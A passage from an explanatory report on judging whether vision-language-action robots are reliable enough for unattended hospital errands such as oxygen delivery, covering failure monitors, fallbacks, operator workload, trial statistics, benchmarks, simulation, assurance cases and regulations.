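| Average step of the alarm, out of 220 | 133 | 129 |
| False alarms | 7.25% | 7.04% |
| Highest false-alarm rate worth accepting | 1.01% | 0.45% |

With OpenVLA-OFT, a monitor that caught a failure early saved 87 steps, or about 9 per cent of the time a reset takes. Interrupting a good run wasted as much time as about 1.24 resets. Over 1,000 runs, the monitor would save the time of about 11 resets and waste the time of about 78. A more sophisticated monitor did worse, interrupting 26.5 per cent of good runs when it should have interrupted 5 per cent.

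These losses include only time, since every failure in the study was a run that timed out. If each caught failure also prevented damage equivalent to one reset, the acceptable false-alarm rate would rise to about 11 per cent, and the monitor in the table would be worth using with OpenVLA-OFT. Many more false alarms would be acceptable if the monitor warned early enough to stop the robot dropping an oxygen cylinder.

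The timeouts also made the usual accuracy scores misleading. Every failed run lasted exactly 220 steps, so a detector that only counted steps scored perfectly. A buyer should ask how well a monitor performs early in a run, and how long before or after a failure it raises an alarm.

### Choosing a fallback

OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 runs in the RESCUE study, and only 14 of them contained a point from which carrying on would probably have worked. A short script that made the arm freeze, lower and release any object, then back away, raised that number to 33. But with a deliberately weakened version of the policy, which failed 51 runs, the same script reduced the number from 50 to 43. Builders therefore need to test a fallback with the policy it interrupts.

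The filter also has to preserve the fallback. In Mootz and colleagues' design, the safe set contains only states from which braking brings the ball to rest without touching anything. The filter should accept an action only if it leads to another state in the set. If the filter rejects the action, the ball brakes and stays in the set. A robot that starts with a working fallback therefore keeps one, as long as the filter's decisions and the braking model are correct.

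On the oxygen errand, the robot should check that it has space to put a cylinder down before it picks one up. Where stopping is unsafe, it needs another fallback, such as clearing a fire doorway before it stops or holding a patient's weight while it calls for help. The fallback policies in UNISafe and in Cao and Bansal's system were learned inside the same world model as the safety value, so one error in that model can affect both. A mechanical brake or a fixed holding torque does not depend on the world model.

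### Whether a small verified layer is enough

Some engineers argue that nobody needs to trust the learned model if a small, verified layer checks everything it does. This is largely right for force limits. A circuit that limits the current to the gripper's motor also limits grip force, whatever the VLA outputs. Engineers can test the circuit thoroughly, and updating the VLA doesn't change it. The argument also holds for collisions if the robot measures distance and braking reliably.

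But a small filter may depend on much larger components. Agarwal's filter needs a vision-language model to name the hazard and a detector to locate it, so verifying the 2-millisecond calculation would cover few of the possible failures.

The policy and the filter may also fail for the same reason. Suppose a robot makes 10,000 movements a day, as in Rachman and colleagues' example, and its policy proposes a dangerous movement once in every 1,000, or ten a day. A filter that misses 2 per cent of dangerous proposals would let one through about every five days if its misses were independent of the policy's mistakes. But if every dangerous proposal came from an underestimated load and the filter used the same estimate, all ten a day could get through.

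The argument is weakest for harms that depend on meaning. Suppose two identical vials are waiting at the pharmacy, and only one is for the patient in bed 3. Delivering either takes the same route, speed and grip force. A filter that receives only this information has to produce the same output for both deliveries, just as the maze filter did when it couldn't detect the block. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user provide an image of what to avoid, but an image of a vial doesn't show which patient it is for.

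Builders can sometimes turn a question of meaning into a fact that simple code can check, such as by having the robot scan a patient's wristband when it delivers medicine. Other questions, such as whether a patient has finished with her oxygen, can't be checked this way. Ando acknowledges that existing robot standards don't resolve hazards of this kind, and suggests marking some proposals as needing a person's approval.

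### Calling a person

A person usually can't take over fast enough to prevent a collision. If an operator needs 10 seconds to notice a call and understand the scene, a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second travels 15 metres in that time. The fallback therefore has to put the robot in a state where it can wait until the operator decides what happens next.

When a robot stops and calls the control room for help, it should report what it was asked to do, what it is carrying, how much the load weighs and why it stopped. People nearby also need a stop button that works without the network, because they can react sooner than someone in the control room.

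The operator's workload depends heavily on false alarms. If a hospital's robots make 400 successful trips a day, a monitor with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate makes 20 unnecessary calls, which take 40 minutes at two minutes each. A rate of 26.5 per cent, which one monitor reached in the RESCUE study, would mean 106 calls and about three and a half hours of work. Robots that ask before acting add to these calls, so the hospital should count both kinds when it decides how many operators it needs.

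Waiting times rise sharply as an operator approaches full capacity. If calls arrive at random at a rate of λ an hour, and one operator can handle μ an hour on average, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait in hours:

w = λ / (μ(μ − λ))

The formula holds when handling times vary randomly, with many short calls and a few long ones. Suppose each robot calls once an hour and the operator can handle 30 calls an hour. The average wait is 4 minutes with 20 robots and 28 minutes with 28 robots, even though the operator still has a little spare time. A patient on a quarter-full cylinder may have only 7 minutes of oxygen left, so a robot bringing the replacement can't wait its turn.

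The formula also fails when calls have a common cause. A network fault could stop 20 robots at once, as the San Francisco power cut stopped many cars. If each call takes two minutes, the last robot waits 38 minutes. The hospital should decide in advance which calls to answer first, starting with those where a patient's treatment depends on the robot. It also needs staff who can move a stopped robot by hand, and a porter who can carry the oxygen instead.

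I found no measurements of any of this for robots run by VLAs.

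## Deciding whether the evidence of reliability is enough

Since nobody has published such measurements, a hospital will probably have to count failures itself. Suppose a supplier demonstrates 25 oxygen deliveries in a row without a mistake. A robot that fails on 5 per cent of its trips would still manage this 28 per cent of the time. Statisticians express the remaining doubt as a 95 per cent upper bound. This is the failure rate p at which a clean record of n trips would have only a 5 per cent chance:

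(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 25 trips, p is 11 per cent. Getting it below 1 per cent takes 299 trips without a failure, or 473 with one.

Showing that harm is rare takes far more trips than that. If a robot completed 1,000 trips without harming anyone, the upper bound on its rate of harm would be 0.3 per cent, so a fleet making 400 trips a day could still harm someone more than once a day. To show by the same method that the fleet harms someone less than once a year, it would have to complete about 437,000 trips without harming anyone, which would take three years.

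The formula assumes that the trips are independent and resemble the ones the robot will make in use. Ten trips a day for 30 days make 300 trips, but all the trips on one day share the same floor, the same staff and perhaps the same badly adjusted sensor. A common rough correction divides the number of trips by:

1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of trips per day and r is the correlation between the results of trips on the same day. If r is 0.2, the 300 trips provide about as much evidence as 107 independent trips, and the upper bound rises from 1 per cent to 2.8 per cent. The engineer can't estimate r from a record with no failures, so has to use more frequent events, such as near misses or calls for help.

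The hospital should also set the number of trips and the definition of a failure before the trial starts. A supplier who can run a 25-trip trial up to four times has a 73 per cent chance of getting at least one trial without a failure from the robot that fails on 5 per cent of its trips.

### From single steps to a whole errand

It is cheaper to test the steps of an errand separately and multiply their success rates:

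P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If each step of a ten-step errand succeeds 99 per cent of the time, multiplying the rates gives a success rate of about 90 per cent for the whole errand. At 95 per cent per step, it gives only about 60 per cent. This calculation is exact if each rate is measured during the errand, after the earlier steps have succeeded. Rates from separate tests can be multiplied only if success at one step doesn't depend on the results of the others. Without that assumption, ten steps at 95 per cent could give anything from 50 per cent, if every failure falls on a different attempt, to 95 per cent, if the same attempts fail at every step.

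When each step is tested separately, the robot usually starts a grasp from a tidy position. On the errand, it may have parked 5 cm off or picked up the last cylinder crookedly, even though both steps counted as successes. Multiplying the separate success rates can therefore overestimate the success rate of the whole errand.

The multiplied figure can also be too low, because a robot that notices a failed step can try again. If each retry also succeeds 95 per cent of the time, allowing one retry per step raises the success rate for the ten-step errand to 97.5 per cent. But a robot that failed because it underestimated the cylinder's weight will probably fail the same way again. The hospital needs at least some trials of whole errands to find out whether the multiplied figure is close to the real rate.

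### A blind trial on a real robot

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) reviewed 13 papers on robot policies. The papers typically used 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none gave confidence intervals. Estimating a success rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 380 trials.

PhAIL is his company's attempt to do better. Robotics and Automation News (2026) covered its launch on 31 March. A robot arm moves wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries one at a time from one bin to another. The company trained four models on the same 449 demonstrations. ACT learned from these alone, while the other three had been pretrained on other data. Software chooses at random which model runs next and doesn't tell the operator which one, so the operator can't favour a model, even unintentionally, when arranging the items or deciding whether to stop the robot.

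The benchmark records how long each item takes instead of only whether the robot succeeds. If T is the time needed to place one item, the basic result is a curve:

F(t) = P(T ≤ t)

An item that the robot loses for good counts as taking infinite time, so the curve levels off below 1. The curve's final height shows the robot's reliability, and its steepness shows the robot's speed. To get a single number, Arkhangelskiy caps every time at 240 seconds and takes the average. For example, a robot that places nine items in 20 seconds each and loses the tenth averages 42 seconds. He then divides the average for a person operating the same arm by the average for the model.

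The last column of the table gives this ratio. The other columns come from the launch post, *Introducing PhAIL*.

| | Items per hour | Items moved in time | Minutes between failures or calls for help | Speed relative to a person operating the arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person using their hands | 1,331 | 100% | | |
| Person operating the arm | 330 | 100% | | 100% |
| π0.5 | 64 | 48.5% | 4.0 | 13.8% |
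| GR00T N1.6 | 60 | 47.7% | 3.9 | 13.3% |
| ACT | 44 | 35.0% | 3.6 | 10.5% |
| SmolVLA | 18 | 10.8% | 2.7 | 6.4% |

The best model moved about 5 per cent as many items an hour as a person working by hand, which is the comparison a hospital needs when deciding whether to replace a porter. An engineer deciding what to improve needs the comparison with a person operating the arm. It is more favourable to the model because it leaves out the limits of the arm and its controls. Those limits reduce the rate by a factor of about four, and the policy reduces it by a further factor of about five.

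The ranking depends on the measure. GR00T had the highest success rate within 30 seconds, π0.5 was slightly ahead on the ratio in the table, and ACT was the most likely to beat the human operator on a single item. For the oxygen errand, the natural measure is the share of cylinders that arrive before the patient's supply runs out. The hospital should choose this measure before seeing the results.

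Arkhangelskiy also proposes a way to compare two models with fewer trials, using the largest vertical gap between their curves. This method distinguished ACT from GR00T with 25 trials per object, whereas he calculates that detecting a 5-point difference in success rates would take 600 to 1,500 paired trials. It needs fewer trials partly because a difference anywhere between the curves, even in speed alone, is easier to detect. Thirty trials may be enough to show that two robots behave differently, but are too few to show that either one rarely drops a cylinder.

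The benchmark's most useful result for a buyer may have come from an accident in how the bins were placed. When one bin blocked the camera's view of the other, GR00T's completion rate fell by 22 points, while the gap between GR00T and π0.5 was less than 1 point. A hospital that mounts its camera on a different wall from the supplier's therefore can't rely on the supplier's figure.

Newer models have since overtaken these four. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) puts the odds at about 100 to 1 that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, outscores the older model π0 on the same benchmark. But a large lead over older models does not show that a model is reliable. On the real robots of another benchmark, RoboDojo-RC, the best language model fully completed only one in ten of the hardest tasks and needed about 30 minutes and $115 for each success.

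Playground, which evaluates robot models commercially, calculates that the figure would reach nine in ten within a year if progress continued at its pace since September, but only about a quarter at the pace of the past two years. The faster projection extrapolates a year ahead from less than three months of progress. Even if it proves right, a robot that fails one time in ten would not be ready to carry oxygen alone.

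### Where robots already work unaided

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), written for the research institute Epoch AI, surveys 14 robot tasks. It covers reliability, speed, cost and whether each robot could cope with new places and objects, with ratings from February 2026.

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Commercial use | Picking varied items in warehouses, underwater inspection |
| Pilot use | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
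| Works in the laboratory | Sorting packages, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Serious limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a computer, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out rubbish |
| Early research | Assembling furniture, cooking simple meals |

Robots that mainly travel are ahead of robots that mainly handle things. Rivière and Denain explain that a robot can be 10 cm off course when crossing a room but not when grasping a glass. The exception is warehouse picking, where companies can design the workplace around the robot. Roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed put reliability there above 99 per cent.

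The oxygen errand includes both kinds of work. Aethon's T3 robots already travel between hospital floors on their own, at under 3 km an hour, and Amazon's Proteus moves loads of up to 400 kg around single-floor warehouses. Picking a cylinder out of an untidy store room is much more like the tasks lower in the table. A hospital could therefore buy a robot that only drives and have a porter load it, or install a fixed rack to make the picking more like warehouse work.

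The survey's weakest inference concerns transport inside buildings, where it has no direct measurements of reliability and takes continued use as a sign that reliability is high. But a robot can stay in service for years because staff keep stepping in when it fails. Ando, in *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, warns about this hidden labour and gives the example of an engineer who repeatedly restarts a robot that has few collisions. Before treating another hospital's experience as evidence, a buyer should ask how often someone had to free the robot from a lift.

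Some of the survey's best figures also come from companies describing their own products. DYNA Robotics reports that its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, with a success rate of 99.4 per cent. That means about five failures, which puts an upper bound of roughly 1.2 per cent on the failure rate. The trial was large by the standards of robotics, but it covered only napkins. Rivière and Denain advise readers not to assume that a robot can handle new objects or places unless someone has shown it doing so.

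### Trials inside a world model

Simulated trials might make up for the shortage of real ones, since a computer could run 437,000 deliveries without wearing out a robot. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes software that reconstructs a real task as a simulation, then varies details such as the clutter, physics and camera position. In one demonstration, a two-armed robot packs a box using the same movements in simulation and in reality, and the results match closely. World Labs says its simulated tests predict how policies rank on real robots and where they fail.

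A hospital deciding whether to let a robot work unattended needs to know the robot's failure rate, so a ranking isn't enough. The surgical simulator described earlier overestimated success by 14 points on average.

An engineer can correct the simulator with a modest number of real trips. The method is to recreate each real trip in simulation from the same starting point, then calculate:

estimated success = simulated success rate + average of (real result − simulated result)

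Each result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The first term comes from a large set of simulated trips, and the second from the pairs. Suppose 10,000 simulated trips give 95 per cent success. In 100 pairs, the simulator predicts 95 successes but the robot achieves 88, and the two disagree on nine trips. The corrected estimate is 88 per cent, with a standard error of 2.9 points. The 100 real trips alone would give 88 per cent with a standard error of 3.2 points, so the 10,000 simulated trips add about as much information as 23 more real trips.

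Now suppose the simulator had predicted 90 successes and been wrong on only two trips, and the success rate in the large set was also 90 per cent. The standard error would fall to 1.4 points, and the simulated trips would be worth about 400 real ones. How useful simulated trips are therefore depends on how often each one matches its real counterpart, and a supplier should be able to show how often that happens. The method also requires the real trips to be a fair sample of the conditions in the large set.

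Such checks are hardest for rare events, where simulation would be most useful. Since February 2026, Waymo has used the Waymo World Model, which builds on the general world model Genie 3, to show its driving software scenes that cars rarely encounter, such as tornadoes, elephants and snow on the Golden Gate Bridge. The model generates lidar readings (distances measured with laser pulses) and can turn dashcam video into a simulation. Engineers can change the car's actions, rearrange the scene or describe the weather in words.

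Nobody has enough recordings of cars meeting elephants to check how accurate such a scene is. The tool is therefore more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. If the simulated car drives into floodwater, engineers can investigate the cause and try to reproduce it on a test track. If the car stops, they learn less, because real water may reflect light differently or hide a deeper hole.

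Simulated trials can also be circular. Suppose a hospital robot learned to take corners inside a world model that wrongly keeps tall loads upright, and the supplier tests it in the same model. Ten thousand trips would show no falls, giving an upper bound of 0.03 per cent on the fall rate, while in the real hospital the load might fall on one trip in 20. More simulated trips would lower the bound further but would not reveal the error. A second world model trained on the same recordings would probably share it.

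An engineer can check the learned simulator by running a policy that is known to tip its load and seeing whether the simulated load falls. Past accidents can also serve as tests, provided the simulator wasn't trained on them. A physics simulator with measured masses and friction gives a more independent check than another learned model, although it will have errors of its own.

Simulated scores can also hide failures when they include partial credit. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong reports on a test of nine language models with a simulated Unitree G1. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71 out of 100 with partial credit but completed only 61 of its 100 attempts. None of the models got any laundry into the washing machine. In a separate experiment, seven models broke a dish at least once after being told it was fragile.

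### Building an assurance case

Engineers combine trials, simulations and physical measurements in an assurance case, which states a claim, the evidence for it, the argument connecting the two, and the conditions that would invalidate the case. They usually call it a safety case when the claim is about safety.

The claim for the oxygen robot might be that during the day it carries up to six upright cylinders from a marked rack in the gas store to ward 4 and causes harm on fewer than one trip in 10,000. Here is a sketch of the case for that claim.

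| Part of the claim | Argument | Evidence | What would void it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot takes the cylinders the nurse wants | It asks when more than one choice fits | Results on several hundred marked requests from day staff | Use at night, or a new language model |
| It never takes a cylinder in use | It takes cylinders only from the marked rack | Paired tests with the tube connected and loose, and regular checks of the rack | Staff start keeping patients' cylinders there |
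| It stops before hitting anyone | A separate controller sets the speed limit from the measured load | Braking tests with several loads on wet and dry floors | New brakes, a new floor coating or a load above 120 kg |
| No cylinder falls | Clamps hold the cylinders, and the controller limits speed in turns | 300 loaded turns at the tightest corner | A taller cylinder or different clamps |
| The ward doesn't run out of oxygen | A porter takes over if the robot is two minutes late | Records of late trips, and a drill in which every robot stops | Too few porters, or a patient with less oxygen left than the plan assumes |

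If each of the five parts fails harmfully on at most one trip in 50,000, the whole errand fails harmfully on at most one trip in 10,000. This holds even if the failures aren't independent, because the chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of their chances.

Proving one in 50,000 by trial alone would take about 150,000 trips for each part, but the assurance case can use physical margins instead. Suppose that in 30 tests with a full load, the robot needs 45 cm to stop on average, with a standard deviation of 2 cm, and that the controller always leaves 60 cm. Ordinary variation would almost never use up the extra 15 cm. The remaining risk is a change, such as a worn brake or an oil spill. A braking test at the start of each shift would catch the worn brake. The 300 turns only put the chance of a fall on one turn below 1 per cent, so to establish a physical margin for turning, the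 engineer should also measure how close the load came to tipping.

A reviewer should look for ways all the evidence could be true and the claim still false. In the sketch, the robot could pass every paired test and then take a cylinder that a nurse had briefly set down on the rack while changing a patient's mask. A load sensor that reads too low would also undermine both the argument about stopping and the one about falling, so the engineer has to include that fault in the estimate for each part. The supplier has an interest in finding the case convincing, so the hospital has good reason to pay someone else to look for flaws in it.

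The last column of the table covers more than an operating domain usually does. Ando calls the full set of conditions a "site envelope", which includes staff routines, software connections, permissions and the limits of the model as well as floors and lighting. A delivery robot may be inside its mapped area but outside its envelope because the lifts are overloaded. Ando also argues that a high average must not make up for a failure in a critical area. Under his scheme, a robot with excellent delivery times but no record of its software changes isn't ready for use.

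The paper's most practical proposal is to publish a short evidence card with results. The card would list the number of trials, the human interventions, the set-up effort, the fallback and the conditions excluded, and "not measured" would be an acceptable entry. The paper has no field data showing that robots with better cards later have fewer failures, but it explains how to test this by comparing early scores with later interventions.

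### What the rules require

None of the main standards and laws was written for a robot that carries oxygen through a public corridor on a nurse's spoken instruction. The table lists the editions and dates that matter at the end of 2026.

| Rule | Date | Main demand | Treatment of software updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | New editions, February 2025 | Risk assessment and dependable safety functions for industrial robots and their workplaces | Changes call for a new look at the risks |
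| ISO 3691-4 | Second edition, 2023 | Detection of people, braking and suitable operating zones for driverless trucks | Changes to safety functions call for new checks |
| ISO 21448 | June 2022 | A search for hazards that arise in road vehicles when no part has broken | Monitoring continues in use, and new hazards go back to the designers |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, March 2023 | A safety case for an autonomous product, with independent assessment | The case has to stay valid as the product changes |
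| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Safety requirements for machines, with outside assessment of some safety functions that use machine learning | Someone who makes an unplanned change that adds risk can take on the manufacturer's duties |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Risk management, records and human oversight | A substantial modification needs a new assessment, but changes planned and assessed at the start don't |
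| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules for medical devices | In force, with final guidance on planned AI changes since December 2024 | Evidence of safety and effectiveness that suits the device's risk | An authorised plan can cover specified future changes |

The two robot standards cover less of the errand than their titles suggest. ISO 10218 excludes healthcare uses and service robots in places open to the public. ISO 3691-4 is closer, because a delivery robot is in effect a small driverless truck, but the standard doesn't cover the additional hazards of public areas or dangerous loads. A supplier can therefore hold a genuine certificate that doesn't cover the visitors in the corridor or the cylinders on the trolley. Neither standard explains how to recheck a VLA after further training.

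ISO 21448 and UL 4600 are more useful for the problems of learned models. ISO 21448 is for road vehicles, but it addresses hazards that arise when no part has broken, as in San Antonio, where a car detected floodwater and drove on. UL 4600 requires an argument of the kind sketched above and leaves the developer to justify what level of risk is acceptable.

How the two EU laws and the FDA's rules apply depends on what the robot is for. A robot that only transports sealed cylinders is probably not a medical device, but one that turns up a patient's oxygen or supports her as she walks probably is. The manufacturer should settle the robot's purpose early, because adding one function could change what evidence is needed. The AI Act's dates have already moved once, from August 2026 and August 2027, so a hospital signing a multi-year contract should check them again.

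### When an update makes the evidence out of date

A small change to the software can make a robot behave very differently. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra directed real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software and in all 10 with a modified version, though the AI model was the same. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. This change was an improvement, but Waymo's trouble with school buses also began with a software release. Ten successes in ten attempts also still leave an upper bound of 26 per cent on the failure rate.

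Frequent updates can make a proper trial impossible. A robot that makes ten trips a day needs a month to complete a 300-trip trial. If its supplier updates the software every month, the results will apply to the old version by the time the trial ends.

The hospital can avoid part of this problem by buying a robot whose speed-limiting controller is separate from the VLA. The braking tests then remain valid if an update doesn't change the controller or its sensors. Engineers still have to redo the tests of understanding, but many of these can use recorded requests and don't need the robot to move. They can also run the new version alongside the old one for a while, without the robot carrying out the new version's proposed actions, and examine the cases where the two disagree. However, only real trips can test how the new version handles the consequences of its own actions.

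The FDA's approach to planned changes would be a good model even for a robot that isn't a medical device. A manufacturer describes what it intends to change, how it will test each change and what harm could result. If the FDA authorises the plan, changes within it don't need a new application. A hospital could put the same terms in its contract, along with a right to refuse updates and to return to the previous version.

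How much evidence is enough also depends on whether someone is supervising the robot. If a porter walks beside it, ready to stop it and carry the oxygen himself, the hospital can start with fairly weak evidence and count failures as it goes. If the hospital withdraws the porter after 299 trips without a failure, it accepts that the robot may still fail on one trip in 100. That failure rate may be tolerable when the robot is restocking a ward and nobody is waiting for the cylinder.
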